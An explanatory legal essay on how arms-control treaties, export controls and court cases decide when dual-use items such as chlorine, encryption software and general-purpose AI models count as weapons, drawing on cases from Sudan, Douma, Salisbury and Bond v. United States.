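# When does a general technology count as a weapon? Legal tests from chemicals to general-purpose AI

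## Why the law needs a line, and the tests it uses to draw one

A general-purpose technology has many uses, most of them civilian, and its maker does not determine what buyers will do with it. Examples include industrial chemicals, encryption software, small drones, satellites and artificial intelligence (AI) models. Chlorine can disinfect a city's drinking water or choke soldiers. An encryption program can protect a bank transfer or an army's orders, a quadcopter can inspect a roof or drop a grenade, and an AI model can help an engineer repair the control software of a waterworks or help an intruder break into it. Governments want to keep the civilian uses and stop some of the military ones, so they need a trigger, which is a test for whether a rule applies to a thing, a person or an act.

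During Sudan's civil war, the army appears to have used chlorine as a weapon near the al-Jaili oil refinery, north of Khartoum, on 5 and 13 September 2024. *Sudan Army Said to Use Chlorine as Weapon* (Kimball, 2026) reports that the French broadcaster France 24 found strong evidence of both attacks. According to France 24's *How did chlorine imported to Sudan for water purification end up being...* (2025), a Sudanese company with links to the army had imported the barrels, supposedly to produce drinking water. France 24 estimated that one barrel would have met the basic water needs of a million people for three months. C4ADS, a research group, used trade records to trace a series of 2024 shipments to an Indian manufacturer that exports chlorine for water treatment. France 24 could not determine the importer's real purpose because neither the company nor the army replied.

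Sudan's government has called American accusations of chemical weapons use "baseless", according to The Standard's *Sudan army used chlorine twice in Khartoum area attacks in 2024*. allAfrica's *Diplomatic Setback At the Hague Fuels Pressure On Sudan* (2026) reported that the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty against such weapons, was still examining the allegations in late November 2026. Whatever the OPCW concludes, a chemist at the port would have correctly identified the chlorine as an ordinary water-treatment chemical.

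### Three bodies of law

Arms-control treaties, export controls and the law of armed conflict all draw such lines. They differ most in the legal consequences for an item that falls on the restricted side.

*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) sorts arms-control agreements between states by the stage at which they apply: some keep states away from the underlying technology, some forbid making or stockpiling a weapon, some cap the number of weapons, and some restrict only their use in war. A complete ban needs a precise definition, because one drawn slightly too wide would outlaw an industry. The Chemical Weapons Convention, as published by the OPCW, therefore exempts toxic chemicals intended for permitted purposes, as long as their types and quantities fit those purposes.

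Export controls require an exporter to get a government licence before sending an item abroad. Officials can grant the licence, refuse it or attach conditions. Because officials can still approve exports, governments can apply these controls to a much wider range of items than they could ban.

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, already prohibits indiscriminate attacks and weapons that cause superfluous injury, as Scharre and Lamberth note. It also limits what armies may attack, and an everyday object such as a bridge can lose its civilian protection because of how an army uses it. These rules limit what a commander may do with an object, or to it, but they don't require anyone to give it up or apply for permission to own it.

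The same barrel can come under export controls, the treaty and the law of armed conflict at different times. Export officials decide whether to approve the shipment before it leaves port, when they may have little more than a form naming a buyer and a use. The treaty applies for as long as somebody holds the barrel, and the law of armed conflict applies when somebody drops it. Each later stage offers better evidence but less chance of preventing harm.

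### How export control works

Export control starts from a control list, an official list of items that need a licence to export. A munitions list covers military items such as tanks, warships and ammunition. A dual-use list covers goods, programs and information with both civilian and military uses, from machine tools to lasers. The *UK Strategic Export Control List* (2025), published by the UK government, contains both kinds, and its entries are much more exact than the word "weapon". The first military entry covers smooth-bore weapons with a calibre below 20 mm and other firearms of 12.7 mm or less. It excludes, among other things, handguns specially designed for slaughtering domestic animals.

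Many of these entries come from four voluntary groups of supplier countries, and a code letter beside each one in the British list shows which group it came from.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group, now 48 governments, dates from 1975, a year after India's test of a nuclear device showed that buyers could misuse technology transferred for peaceful purposes. The Australia Group followed in 1985, after chemical weapons were used in the Iran–Iraq war, according to the WTO's *International export regulations and controls*. Its members require export licences for 89 ingredients of chemical weapons, certain pathogens, and dual-use chemical and biological equipment. They refuse an export only when they have a well-founded concern about diversion to weapons, according to the Australia Group's *Activities*.

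The G7 countries formed the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in 1987. Its 35 members focus on rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kg over at least 300 km. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms and related dual-use items, began work in 1996 as the successor to a Cold War committee that had controlled trade between West and East. Its 42 participating states include Russia. It has a munitions list with 22 main entries and a dual-use list with nine categories.

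None of the four is based on a treaty. Members agree on lists and guidelines, and each government writes them into its own law and decides on its own licences. Wassenaar changes its lists only by consensus, which has lately been hard to reach. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, reports that Russia vetoed several additions, and that a growing number of states and the European Union responded by adopting controls on items members had discussed there.

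The United States divides export control between two sets of regulations. The State Department runs the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover military items on the US Munitions List. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The EAR, often called the dual-use rules, also cover purely civilian items and some exclusively military items that do not warrant control under ITAR, according to BIS's *"Dual use" and other types of items subject to the EAR*.

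Lists inevitably miss things, so governments add catch-all controls, which require a licence for unlisted items when the end use or end user is dangerous. *EAR Part 744*, a set of slides by Tongele, Johnson and colleagues at BIS, explains that an American catch-all takes effect when the exporter knows of a prohibited end use or end user, or when BIS informs the exporter of one. BIS can do this publicly, for instance through its Entity List of named foreign parties, or by sending an is-informed letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for specified transactions.

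Exporters who rely on their own knowledge have to judge their customers, and the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Best Practice Documents* (2018) offer 35 warning questions to help them. The questions include whether the customer wants a product that is too capable for the stated job, declines routine installation, or offers to pay in full in advance. A suspicious answer calls for closer scrutiny but does not by itself mean a refusal.

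Catch-all controls can apply to goods that are not on a control list, but most still require a connection to a weapon. The Wassenaar Arrangement suggests defining "military end-use" as use together with an item on a country's military list. The American catch-alls for nuclear, missile, chemical and biological work likewise specify the weapon whose development they are meant to prevent. The Entity List is looser because, as Tongele and colleagues explain, officials can add a company whose activities run against US national security or foreign policy interests, even if those activities involve no particular weapon. This difference matters for AI because a dangerous use may not correspond to any item on a military list.

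### Five kinds of test

These rules use a small number of triggers, in various mixtures. Knives are enough to tell them apart.

| Test | What decides whether the rule applies | A rule about knives |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose test | What the holder intends to do with the thing | A cook may carry a knife to work; a person on the way to a fight may not |
| Design test | What somebody made or adapted the thing to do | The rule covers fighting daggers and leaves bread knives alone |
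| Parameter test | Whether a measured figure passes a set value | The rule covers blades longer than 8 cm |
| Use test | How somebody in fact uses the thing, or who uses it | Any knife counts once somebody threatens a person with it |
| Capability test | What the thing can do when testers try it on set tasks | The rule covers any blade that pierces a standard protective vest |

The parameter test and the capability test are easy to confuse because both end in a measurement. The parameter test uses blade length as a proxy for danger because anyone with a ruler can check it. The capability test measures whether the blade pierces the vest, which is much closer to the harm itself, but someone has to design and run a fair trial.

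Legal texts combine the tests. The Chemical Weapons Convention applies a purpose test to chemicals and a design test to the shells and devices that release them. The US Munitions List, which is part of ITAR, uses a parameter test to cover guns above .50 calibre, according to the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. ITAR treats purpose very differently from the chemical treaty. Under its *Policy on designating or determining defense articles and services* (eCFR, current to June 2026), the intended use of an article after export is not, by itself, a factor in deciding whether ITAR applies, so sending a howitzer to a museum does not by itself exempt it.

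Capability tests are the newest kind, though ITAR has something close to one because officials may designate an article whose performance capabilities are equivalent to those of an article already on the list. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, took the idea further for AI. As described in *Double-edged tech*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), the order used the term "dual-use" for general-purpose models based on what they might be able to do, such as helping to develop biological weapons or exploiting software flaws.

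### Two errors, and what else a test needs

Any of these tests can fail by covering harmless things (a false alarm) or by leaving out dangerous ones (a missed danger).

Treating a civilian substance such as chlorine as a weapon can harm the people who depend on it. In September 2026 the Vatican's news agency Fides, in allAfrica's *Le chlore, d'agent de potabilisation à arme chimique* (2026), pointed to the risk of an embargo on chlorine, which is essential to civilians, in a country where nearly 17.3 million people lack safe drinking water, according to France 24. Rockets pose a similar problem because the technology in a space launcher is virtually identical to that in a ballistic missile, according to the MTCR. The group's strictest category therefore includes both, and members presume they will refuse an export whatever its purpose, even if the buyer wants only to launch weather satellites.

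The best-documented case of a missed danger comes from nuclear export controls. Until 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group listed only items especially designed or prepared for nuclear use. One member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, evidently Iraq, bought unlisted dual-use equipment and used it to build the listed items for a secret weapons programme. The suppliers responded with a dual-use list, and in 2004 they added a catch-all for unlisted items. Widening a rule this way usually causes more false alarms, which are easier to accept when they lead to a licence application rather than a ban.

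A test with a low error rate is of little use if nobody can apply it, so a test must also be checkable. Wassenaar's criteria for listing a dual-use item include a clear and objective specification and the ability to control its export effectively. Scharre and Lamberth find that simple lines such as "no gas" have lasted better in arms control than complicated ones, and that states need some way to verify that others comply. Parameter tests are easy to check, but purpose tests are hard to check because intentions are invisible. This is why the chemical treaty adds types and quantities, which inspectors can check.

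A test should also be reasonably stable over time. Fixed numbers become outdated as technology improves, so a computing speed that marked out a military machine in one decade is ordinary for a laptop some decades later. The wording of tests also changes, and exporters then have to relearn them. An older text of the *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* relied primarily on whether an article was "inherently military in character". The test in the Code of Federal Regulations (1999) was instead whether an article was designed or adapted for a military application and either lacked predominant civil uses or had significant military value. For items not yet on the list, the current test is whether they give "a critical military or intelligence advantage".

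Finally, a test must be hard to evade. A knife maker facing an 8 cm limit can sell a 7.9 cm blade, and an importer facing a purpose test can write "drinking water" as the intended use on a form. Buyers can also buy from other countries, so Wassenaar members consider whether an item is available outside the group before they list it.

### The AI terms

Evans (2009), in *Technological Ambiguity & the Wassenaar Arrangement*, identified three assumptions behind international cooperation on export controls: that governments can know whom to target, control the transfer of technology between countries, and define the items to be controlled. General-purpose AI makes each of these harder to do.

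A general-purpose AI model is a trained system that can do many tasks, such as writing, programming and answering scientific questions. What it learns in training is stored as numbers called model weights, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. With a hosted model, the provider keeps the weights and users send requests over the internet, so the provider can watch for misuse and close accounts. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download and cannot recall the copies. A border control on a hosted model's weights can therefore stop the transfer of the file, but foreign users can still get much of the benefit by using the model over the internet.

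An agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code, so that it can carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. It can do work that a chatbot would only describe.

When CFG surveyed control lists around the middle of 2024, no widely accepted multilateral framework explicitly classed advanced AI models as dual-use. Several covered software for developing weapons, but Wassenaar and the EU excluded software "generally available to the public", a phrase that fits freely downloadable models fairly well. How export controls apply to AI models became a practical question in June 2026, when the US government issued an export order against two models made by the American company Anthropic.

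Developers safeguard their models by training them to refuse dangerous requests, filtering inputs and outputs, and monitoring accounts. A jailbreak is a way to get past these safeguards. Safeguards complicate a capability test because the same model can show an alarming capability only when they are off. Testers have to decide whether to count the result with safeguards or without them. For an open-weight model, the cautious choice is the result without them, since anyone who has the weights can try to remove the safeguards.

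## Chemicals: a ban that turns on purpose, with lists for inspection

The Chemical Weapons Convention, signed in 1993 and in effect since 1997, treats any toxic chemical as a chemical weapon unless somebody holds it for a permitted purpose, in types and quantities that fit that purpose. Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion.

### Article II, clause by clause

Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention defines chemical weapons as toxic chemicals and their precursors, munitions and devices, and equipment for using those munitions, "together or separately". An empty gas shell is therefore a chemical weapon, and so is a drum of nerve agent.

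A toxic chemical is any chemical whose action on living processes can kill, permanently harm or temporarily incapacitate people or animals. Its origin and production method don't matter. A precursor is any reactant used at any stage in making a toxic chemical, by any method. On their own, these two definitions would cover bleach, most pesticides and many medicines.

An exception then excludes nearly all of these chemicals, since toxic chemicals and precursors are weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". *What is a chemical weapon?*, an explainer from the disarmament research site The Trench, points out that this double negative makes prohibition the default, and that a holder is exempt only by having one of four permitted purposes.

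The treaty permits the use of toxic chemicals for four kinds of purpose. The first is peaceful, including industry, farming, research and medicine. The second is protective, such as testing gas masks against a real nerve agent. The third is military, provided the purpose has no connection with chemical weapons and doesn't depend on toxicity as a method of warfare. Armies may use a poisonous rocket fuel, for example, because they use it to burn. The fourth is law enforcement, including domestic riot control. Police may fire tear gas at a rioting crowd, but the treaty forbids soldiers to use it as a method of warfare.

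The "types and quantities" of chemicals must also be consistent with the stated purpose. A laboratory that tests masks needs grams of nerve agent, so a laboratory with a tonne of it fails the condition even if it says the agent is for testing masks.

For munitions and devices, the drafters switched to a design test. A shell counts if it was "specifically designed" to cause harm by releasing a toxic chemical, and the equipment for using such shells counts on the same basis. The switch makes sense because a shell built to spread poison has no civilian use, so nobody needs to ask what its owner intends. A crop sprayer does have a civilian use, and it stays outside the design test even if somebody fills it with nerve agent. The nerve agent is still a chemical weapon, however, so using a civilian sprayer does not avoid the ban.

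The test for factories combines design and use with numerical limits. A chemical weapons production facility is any equipment, or building housing it, "designed, constructed or used" since 1946 for the last stage of making certain chemicals or for filling weapons with them. A plant is exempt, for example, if the chemical is an unavoidable by-product of permitted work and makes up no more than 3 per cent of the output, as long as the owner's government declares the plant and inspectors can visit.

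### Chlorine at a waterworks and over Douma

Chlorine shows how the clauses work together. It can kill by its chemical action on the lungs, so it is a toxic chemical. A waterworks operator intends to use it to disinfect water, which is a peaceful purpose, but the type and quantity must also fit that purpose. If one barrel meets the basic needs of a million people for three months, as France 24 estimated for the Sudanese shipments, a city of that size needs four barrels a year. A dozen barrels in storage would seem a prudent reserve, but the operator would need to explain several hundred.

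On 7 April 2018, during Syria's civil war, two yellow gas cylinders fell on apartment buildings in Douma, near Damascus. OPCW investigators concluded in January 2023 that there were reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped them and that the chlorine inside killed 43 people. This was the same chemical as at the waterworks, but none of the four purposes fits because the attack depended on the gas being toxic. The chlorine counts as a weapon even though gas cylinders are ordinary industrial containers, because the chemical counts separately from its container.

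The treaty covers possession as well as use, so the chlorine was already a weapon before the helicopter took off. An inspector at the airbase that morning could in principle have identified it as one, but only with evidence of what the crew meant to do.

In practice, the evidence has come slowly and after the attacks. OPCW fact-finders were already examining a string of alleged chlorine attacks from the spring of 2015, according to Arms Control Law's *Investigation of alleged chlorine attacks in the Idlib Governorate (Syria)*. Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) reports that the organisation's staff did not formally accuse a member state until 2020. They found reasonable grounds to hold Syrian government forces responsible for several chemical attacks in late March 2017, including one with chlorine. The legal status of the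 gas was never in serious doubt, but it took three years to establish who had dropped it.

### What the Schedules are for

Inspectors cannot visit every place that holds a toxic chemical. The treaty therefore has an annex with three lists, called Schedules, which are used to decide what governments must declare and where inspectors go. The OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* states that the Schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons", although people often mistake them for a list of such weapons.

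The annex sets out criteria for each list. They are factors to weigh, and a chemical does not have to meet all of them.

| | Schedule 1 | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | A past chemical weapon, a close relative of a listed agent, or toxic enough that it "would" serve as a weapon | Toxic enough that it "could" serve as a weapon | A past chemical weapon, or toxic enough that it "might" serve as one |
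| Role as a precursor | Used in the final step of making a Schedule 1 agent | Used in the final stage, or otherwise important, for making more tightly controlled chemicals | Important for making chemicals on the other two lists |
| Civilian use | Little or none | Some, but not in large commercial quantities | Possibly in large commercial quantities |
| Examples | Sarin, VX, mustard gas, ricin | BZ (an incapacitating drug), thiodiglycol | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide, triethanolamine |

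The burden on industry falls from Schedule 1 to Schedule 3. States may make Schedule 1 chemicals only in small amounts under strict OPCW supervision. Schedule 2 chemicals are subject to declarations, inspections and transfer controls. For Schedule 3, the UK government's *Annual anticipated electronic declaration for Schedule 3 Chemicals* (2025) requires a yearly forecast from any site that will produce more than 30 tonnes of a listed chemical.

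A chemical's place on the lists thus depends on its civilian use as much as its danger. Phosgene killed more soldiers in the First World War than any other gas, yet it is on Schedule 3 because plastics manufacturers use it in bulk. A place on Schedule 1 does not make a substance a weapon either. That schedule includes a nitrogen mustard that was among the first chemotherapy drugs, and a hospital that holds it to treat patients has a permitted purpose.

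Chlorine is not on any Schedule. The world produces more than 55 million tonnes of it a year, according to The Trench, which is too much for any inspectorate to track. The negotiators also thought nobody would choose chlorine as a weapon again. They were wrong, but their mistake only affected what inspectors look at. The ban doesn't depend on the lists, so the chlorine attack on Douma was as unlawful as a sarin attack would have been.

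### When the lists and the purposes needed mending

In March 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter Yulia with a Novichok nerve agent. Both survived. Dawn Sturgess, who had no connection with them, died that July after handling a discarded perfume bottle that contained the agent. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, and Russia denied involvement.

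The agent was not on any Schedule, but it was still a chemical weapon because murder is not a permitted purpose. Because it was unlisted, a government making it had no Schedule 1 declaration to file and no Schedule 1 inspection to expect. Its absence from the Schedules also left room for argument. The Trench observed at the time that Russia tends to stress the Schedules over the general purpose criterion, and that this also affects its position on chlorine.

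Changing the lists is slow, though much easier than changing the treaty. An amendment to the treaty itself fails if a single member votes against it, and every state that voted for it must then ratify it. The *Chemical Weapons Convention*, in the OPCW's consolidated text, sets out a shorter route for the annex on chemicals. The Director-General has 60 days to evaluate a proposal, and the Executive Council has 90 to make a recommendation. If the council recommends the change, members have another 90 days to object. If any member does, the proposal goes to the conference of all members. An approved change normally takes effect 180 days after the Director-General announces it, so even an unopposed proposal can take about a year.

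In November 2019 that conference agreed two sets of additions, one proposed by the United States, Canada and the Netherlands and the other by Russia. Together they added four entries to Schedule 1, which took effect on 7 June 2020, 27 months after the Salisbury attack. They are the only change to the Schedules recorded in the consolidated text. Most of the new entries, like several older ones, cover whole families of molecules, which makes it harder to evade the list by slightly altering a molecule. Member states had declared 2,236 scheduled chemicals by the end of 2023, according to the *Handbook on Chemicals* published by the NACWC, India's national authority for the treaty.

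The other repair concerned law enforcement, a permitted purpose that Article II doesn't define. In 2002 Russian forces pumped an aerosol of powerful opioids into a Moscow theatre where Chechen militants were holding hundreds of hostages. More than 120 hostages died, nearly all of them from the aerosol. A government that counted such an operation as law enforcement could develop and stockpile drugs that act on the central nervous system, along with the means of spraying them, and claim a permitted purpose. In December 2021 the members decided by vote, over Russian opposition, that aerosolised use of such drugs is inconsistent with law enforcement as a permitted purpose.

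Adding the drugs to a Schedule would not have settled that dispute, because they have ordinary uses in hospitals and the disagreement was over how broadly to read one of the four permitted purposes. A purpose test still applies when chemists invent something new, but broad readings of its exceptions can weaken it, so somebody has to keep those exceptions narrow.

### The same formula without inspectors

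The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 used a similar formula two decades before the chemical treaty. It bans biological agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have no justification for protective or other peaceful purposes, and it adds a design test for weapons and delivery equipment. It covers about as much as the chemical treaty, but it has no inspectorate, no on-site checks of routine declarations, and no equivalent of the chemical treaty's challenge inspections, which let one member demand a visit to any location in another.

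The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three depositaries, the governments that keep its official texts, but it ran a very large secret biological weapons programme for most of the next two decades. When anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people, the authorities blamed contaminated meat. Other governments suspected the truth but had no right to send inspectors. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted to the programme in 1992. Negotiators spent years on a verification protocol, which the United States rejected in 2001.

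Biology is harder to inspect than chemistry. A small vial of bacteria can grow into a large stock, so the quantity someone holds, which is the best evidence for a purpose test, reveals less about their intentions. Inspection does not always prevent attacks either. Chlorine attacks in Syria continued after the country had joined the chemical treaty and admitted OPCW teams. Still, those teams could collect evidence and eventually name a culprit, whereas outsiders had to wait for a confession about Sverdlovsk.

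### Bond v. United States

The general purpose criterion has no lower limit on scale. Its wording does not restrict it to armies, terrorists or mass casualties, and American judges had to decide how it applied to a quarrel between two former friends.

The US Supreme Court case *Bond v. United States* (2014) began in 2006, when Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, learned that her closest friend, Myrlinda Haynes, was pregnant by Bond's husband. Bond stole an arsenic compound from her employer and ordered potassium dichromate, which is used in printing photographs, on Amazon. Over about seven months, she went to Haynes's home at least 24 times and spread the chemicals on the car door, mailbox and door knob. Both chemicals can kill in high enough doses, but Bond hoped only to give Haynes an uncomfortable rash. Haynes could see the powder and nearly always avoided it, though she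 once burned her thumb and rinsed it with water.

The local police did nothing, but postal inspectors installed cameras and filmed Bond at the mailbox. Federal prosecutors charged her with mail theft and two counts of possessing and using a chemical weapon. She pleaded guilty, reserved her right to appeal, and received six years in prison.

Congress passed the underlying statute in 1998 to carry out the treaty, and copied the treaty's definitions almost word for word. The statute makes it a crime to possess or use "any chemical weapon". A toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon unless the holder intends a permitted purpose, such as a "peaceful purpose" related to industry, research "or other activity". The sentence can be any number of years in prison, or death if a victim dies. The appeals court conceded that this reading made every kitchen cupboard in America a potential weapons cache.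 It still upheld the conviction, because putting poison on a door knob to hurt somebody is not a peaceful purpose.

All nine justices voted to reverse, though for different reasons. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for six, began with the division of power between the federal government and the states. State law normally governs ordinary assault, and the Court expects Congress to be clear when it means to bring such crimes under federal law. Roberts found the statute unclear because its definition covered far more than the term "chemical weapon" suggests, reading it literally would have severe consequences, and a treaty about war and terrorism gave no reason to read it so broadly.

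Because the definition was in doubt, Roberts relied on the ordinary meaning of "chemical weapon", which he wrote depends on both the particular chemicals and the circumstances. Saying that somebody "used a chemical weapon" means something very different from saying that the person used a chemical and caused some harm. Bond's chemicals did not qualify when spread on a door knob, though they might have if somebody had used them to poison a city's water supply. Under the government's reading, a parent who considered killing the children's goldfish with a few drops of vinegar would be guilty of possessing a chemical weapon.

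Justice Antonin Scalia thought this plainly misread the statute. Bond's chemicals were toxic and her purpose was not peaceful, so he considered them chemical weapons. He argued that when a statute defines a term, judges must follow that definition even where it departs from ordinary usage. He voted for Bond only because he believed Congress had no constitutional power to punish her conduct. Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito would also have rested the decision on constitutional grounds, according to Arms Control Law's *Chemical Weapons before the US Supreme Court* (2014).

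Scalia's reading of the words seems stronger than the majority's, but his practical objection matters more for weapons law. The majority's approach looks to the circumstances in which somebody used the chemical, but use is only one of eleven activities that the statute forbids. The approach doesn't explain what makes a chemical a weapon when somebody merely stockpiles it, so it could not work for a treaty whose inspectors examine stocks before anybody uses them.

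Roberts, writing for the majority, confined the ruling to purely local crimes, left prosecutions for terrorism and mass poisoning untouched, and said the Court had no need to interpret the treaty. The general purpose criterion therefore survives in international law. But the case shows the problem with a rule that has no threshold of seriousness. Sooner or later a prosecutor will apply it to something petty, and a court will look for a reason not to enforce it. A purpose clause for AI, which some have proposed, would face the same difficulty, because people commit many petty wrongs with general-purpose software.

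### New molecules and the models that propose them

*Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment with a commercial AI model that proposes candidate drugs and normally steers away from toxic ones. The researchers changed its settings to favour toxicity, and in under six hours it proposed about 40,000 molecules with high predicted toxicity, including some known chemical warfare agents. They made none of the molecules. A prediction of toxicity can be wrong, and a proposed molecule may be unstable or impossible to produce, so the number measures how quickly the model could generate suggestions rather than how many usable weapons it found.

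If somebody made one of these molecules in order to hurt people, the ban would apply without any change to the Schedules. Article II covers a chemical that can kill, whatever its origin or method of production, and the maker's purpose would not be a permitted one. The ban would also apply if a model found a new route to a known agent from unlisted ingredients, because a precursor is any reactant at any stage of production "by whatever method". The drafters of 1993 were not thinking of AI, but they wanted to cover poisons that nobody had yet invented, and their wording still does so.

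The model, however, is not a chemical weapon under Article II. It is a computer file, so it cannot be a toxic chemical or a precursor, and it is neither a munition nor equipment designed for use directly with one. This is true even if its owner trained it only to design nerve agents, because Article II applies the purpose test to substances.

The treaty covers what people do with the model. Article I forbids states to "develop" chemical weapons or to assist anyone "in any way" in doing so, and members must impose the same prohibitions on people within their jurisdiction. A government that ran such a model as the first step of a weapons programme would very probably be in breach, and a company that knowingly designed a poison for a terrorist might be too. But nobody has to declare a model to the OPCW, and its inspectors do not inspect models as they do chemical plants.

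The OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in March by a working group of 15 experts after a year's study, acknowledges that the organisation has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI and explains why misuse would be hard to detect. Making a nerve agent has always required ingredients and equipment that are difficult to get, as well as knowledge that chemists gain in the lab by troubleshooting and scaling up. AI planning tools now help to find routes, choose reagents and set reaction conditions. This lowers the knowledge barrier, so access to ingredients and equipment matters more as a barrier. It is uncertain how much these tools help a person without training, and the trials with novices have mostly been in biology.

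Automated laboratories somewhat weaken the remaining barriers. In a cloud laboratory, customers send instructions over the internet and robots carry out the experiment at the provider's site. The working group cites a count of 15 organisations offering this service. A customer who combined a planning tool with one could in principle design and make a complex molecule without buying the ingredients or touching the equipment. Governments that monitor purchases of chemicals and equipment would then have only part of the information they need.

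AI also widens the gap between what the treaty bans and what inspectors routinely check. According to the working group, thousands of possible relatives of known agents may be similarly lethal and fall outside the current controls, creating "blind spots" where somebody could get around the Schedules. Any of these substances would be illegal as soon as somebody made it as a weapon, but it would not appear in a declaration of scheduled chemicals.

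Several of the group's 16 recommendations try to narrow that gap. One is that the OPCW use the same kind of AI tools to map the chemicals similar to known agents and predict their toxicity and how detectors would register them. That could help with the four entries added in 2020, for which little public information exists. Such a map would look much like the output of the 2022 experiment, and the legal difference is again the purpose, which here is protection.

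Other recommendations concern new evidence of intent. One is that the OPCW should draw up a list of warning signs, such as unusual patterns of queries on a synthesis-planning platform, anonymous access for sensitive requests, or rapid work on novel precursors with no evident commercial or research reason. An inspector can compare a stock of chlorine with its stated purpose, but a design tool has no stock, so the nearest equivalent is the record of what a user asked it to do.

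Those records belong to the companies that run the tools. The working group found that some of these companies do little or nothing to check who their users are, and that other tools are open-source and run on the user's own computer, so no provider sees the queries. It recommends that the OPCW keep a current list of vendors, make them aware of the risks and encourage them to control access. Vendors could, for example, verify users, block attempts to design prohibited chemicals and test models for dangerous capabilities before release. The working group proposes only outreach to these vendors, whereas a chemical company that makes enough of a scheduled substance must file a declaration and admit inspectors.

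## Cryptography: a civilian tool listed as a munition, then taken off the list

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the end of 1996, the US Munitions List put nearly all encryption software in the same legal class as tanks and howitzers. A program's purpose and users made no difference, although they would have been the main question under the chemical treaty. Between 1996 and 2000, the US government gave up most of this control, after trying for several years to separate controlled from uncontrolled software by key length.

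### How a program became a munition

For most of history, governments and armies were the main users of secret codes, so it was natural to list cipher machines with other military equipment. Civilian use grew from the 1970s, when academics began publishing new methods and banks were sending more payments between computers, but the munitions list's entry stayed broad. In the mid-1990s it covered cryptographic software "with the capability of maintaining secrecy or confidentiality of information" (reproduced in *Karn v. US Dept. of State*, U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 1996). The entry applied however weak the encryption was and whether or not the customer was military. The main exception was for some mass-market products, in practice those with short keys, which could be moved to the dual-use list through a quick procedure.

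Anyone who exported a listed program without a licence risked ten years in prison. Officials counted posting a program on the internet as exporting it, because people abroad could download it. A programmer therefore needed an arms export licence to post encryption code on a public website, even to share it with colleagues across town.

Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting e-mail, in 1991. Copies soon appeared on the internet and spread abroad. Federal investigators spent about three years examining whether he had illegally exported a munition, and prosecutors closed the case in January 1996 without bringing charges. The Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999) mentions the investigation in a footnote, along with a programmer who officials found had violated the export rules by posting encryption code and a professor who had held back work for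 fear of those rules. The threat of prosecution could deter people from publishing such work, but the government had no way to recall a program that people in many countries already had.

### Three lawsuits over source code

Programmers write source code, text that other programmers can read. A program called a compiler turns it into object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. Three Americans went to court over whether the government could require a licence for source code.

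In February 1994 Philip Karn, a software engineer, asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that prints the source code for several encryption methods. The department told him he did not. A week after that answer he asked about a diskette containing the same code, and the department classed it as a defence article. Karn argued that the code was already public. In a letter rejecting his appeal, the Department of State (1994) replied that its public-domain exemption covered only "technical data", which did not include cryptographic software. It also considered the code on the diskette too strategically important to release.

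Judge Charles Richey ruled against Karn in March 1996. Congress had barred courts from reviewing what the executive puts on the munitions list, and Richey held that the bar also covered the decision that a particular disk falls under an entry. He assumed without deciding that the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects source code. He held that the government could still restrict the disk because its concern was foreign intelligence targets hiding their messages, not the ideas in the code. Courts allow such a restriction if it serves an important interest and is no broader than necessary.

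Karn objected that foreigners could already get the code from the book or the internet. Richey treated this as a disagreement with the president's foreign policy and declined to examine it. He found it rational to treat the book and the disk differently, since copying code from paper takes more time and effort. That reasoning met the undemanding legal standard, but the distinction was a weak security measure, because any foreign intelligence service could have someone type in the code.

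Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption method called Snuffle, which he had developed as a doctoral student at Berkeley. He had written an academic paper, two short programs and instructions in English. The State Department told him he needed a licence for all of them. After he sued, it dropped that requirement for the paper but not for the programs or the instructions.

Bernstein wrote Snuffle partly to criticize the munitions list, which controlled encryption but not hash functions. A hash function turns an input into a short output of fixed length, and programmers use it for jobs such as checking files for errors. Bernstein showed how to use one to encrypt messages. Officials classed his code as a munition even though it left out the hash function and so could not encrypt anything on its own.

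The Commerce Department had taken over the licensing of civilian encryption by the time the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, decided the case in May 1999. The judges ruled two to one for Bernstein. They found that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. The licence requirement was therefore a prior restraint, a rule that makes people get official permission before they publish. American courts rarely accept prior restraints. Under this one, officials could refuse a licence whenever an export might conflict with "national security and foreign policy interests", with no more specific standard. They had 90 days to decide, but they could refer an application to the president, who had no deadline, and applicants could not challenge a refusal in court.

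The government mainly argued that source code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can control a machine. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had recommended controlling encryption software "solely on the basis of what it does". The majority answered that speech does not lose its protection because it has some practical function. Judge Thomas Nelson dissented, reasoning that exporting encryption code is closer to conduct than to speech because most people who obtain the code want to encrypt things and have no interest in discussing it. He would still have let Bernstein argue that the rules were unconstitutional as applied to his own academic work.

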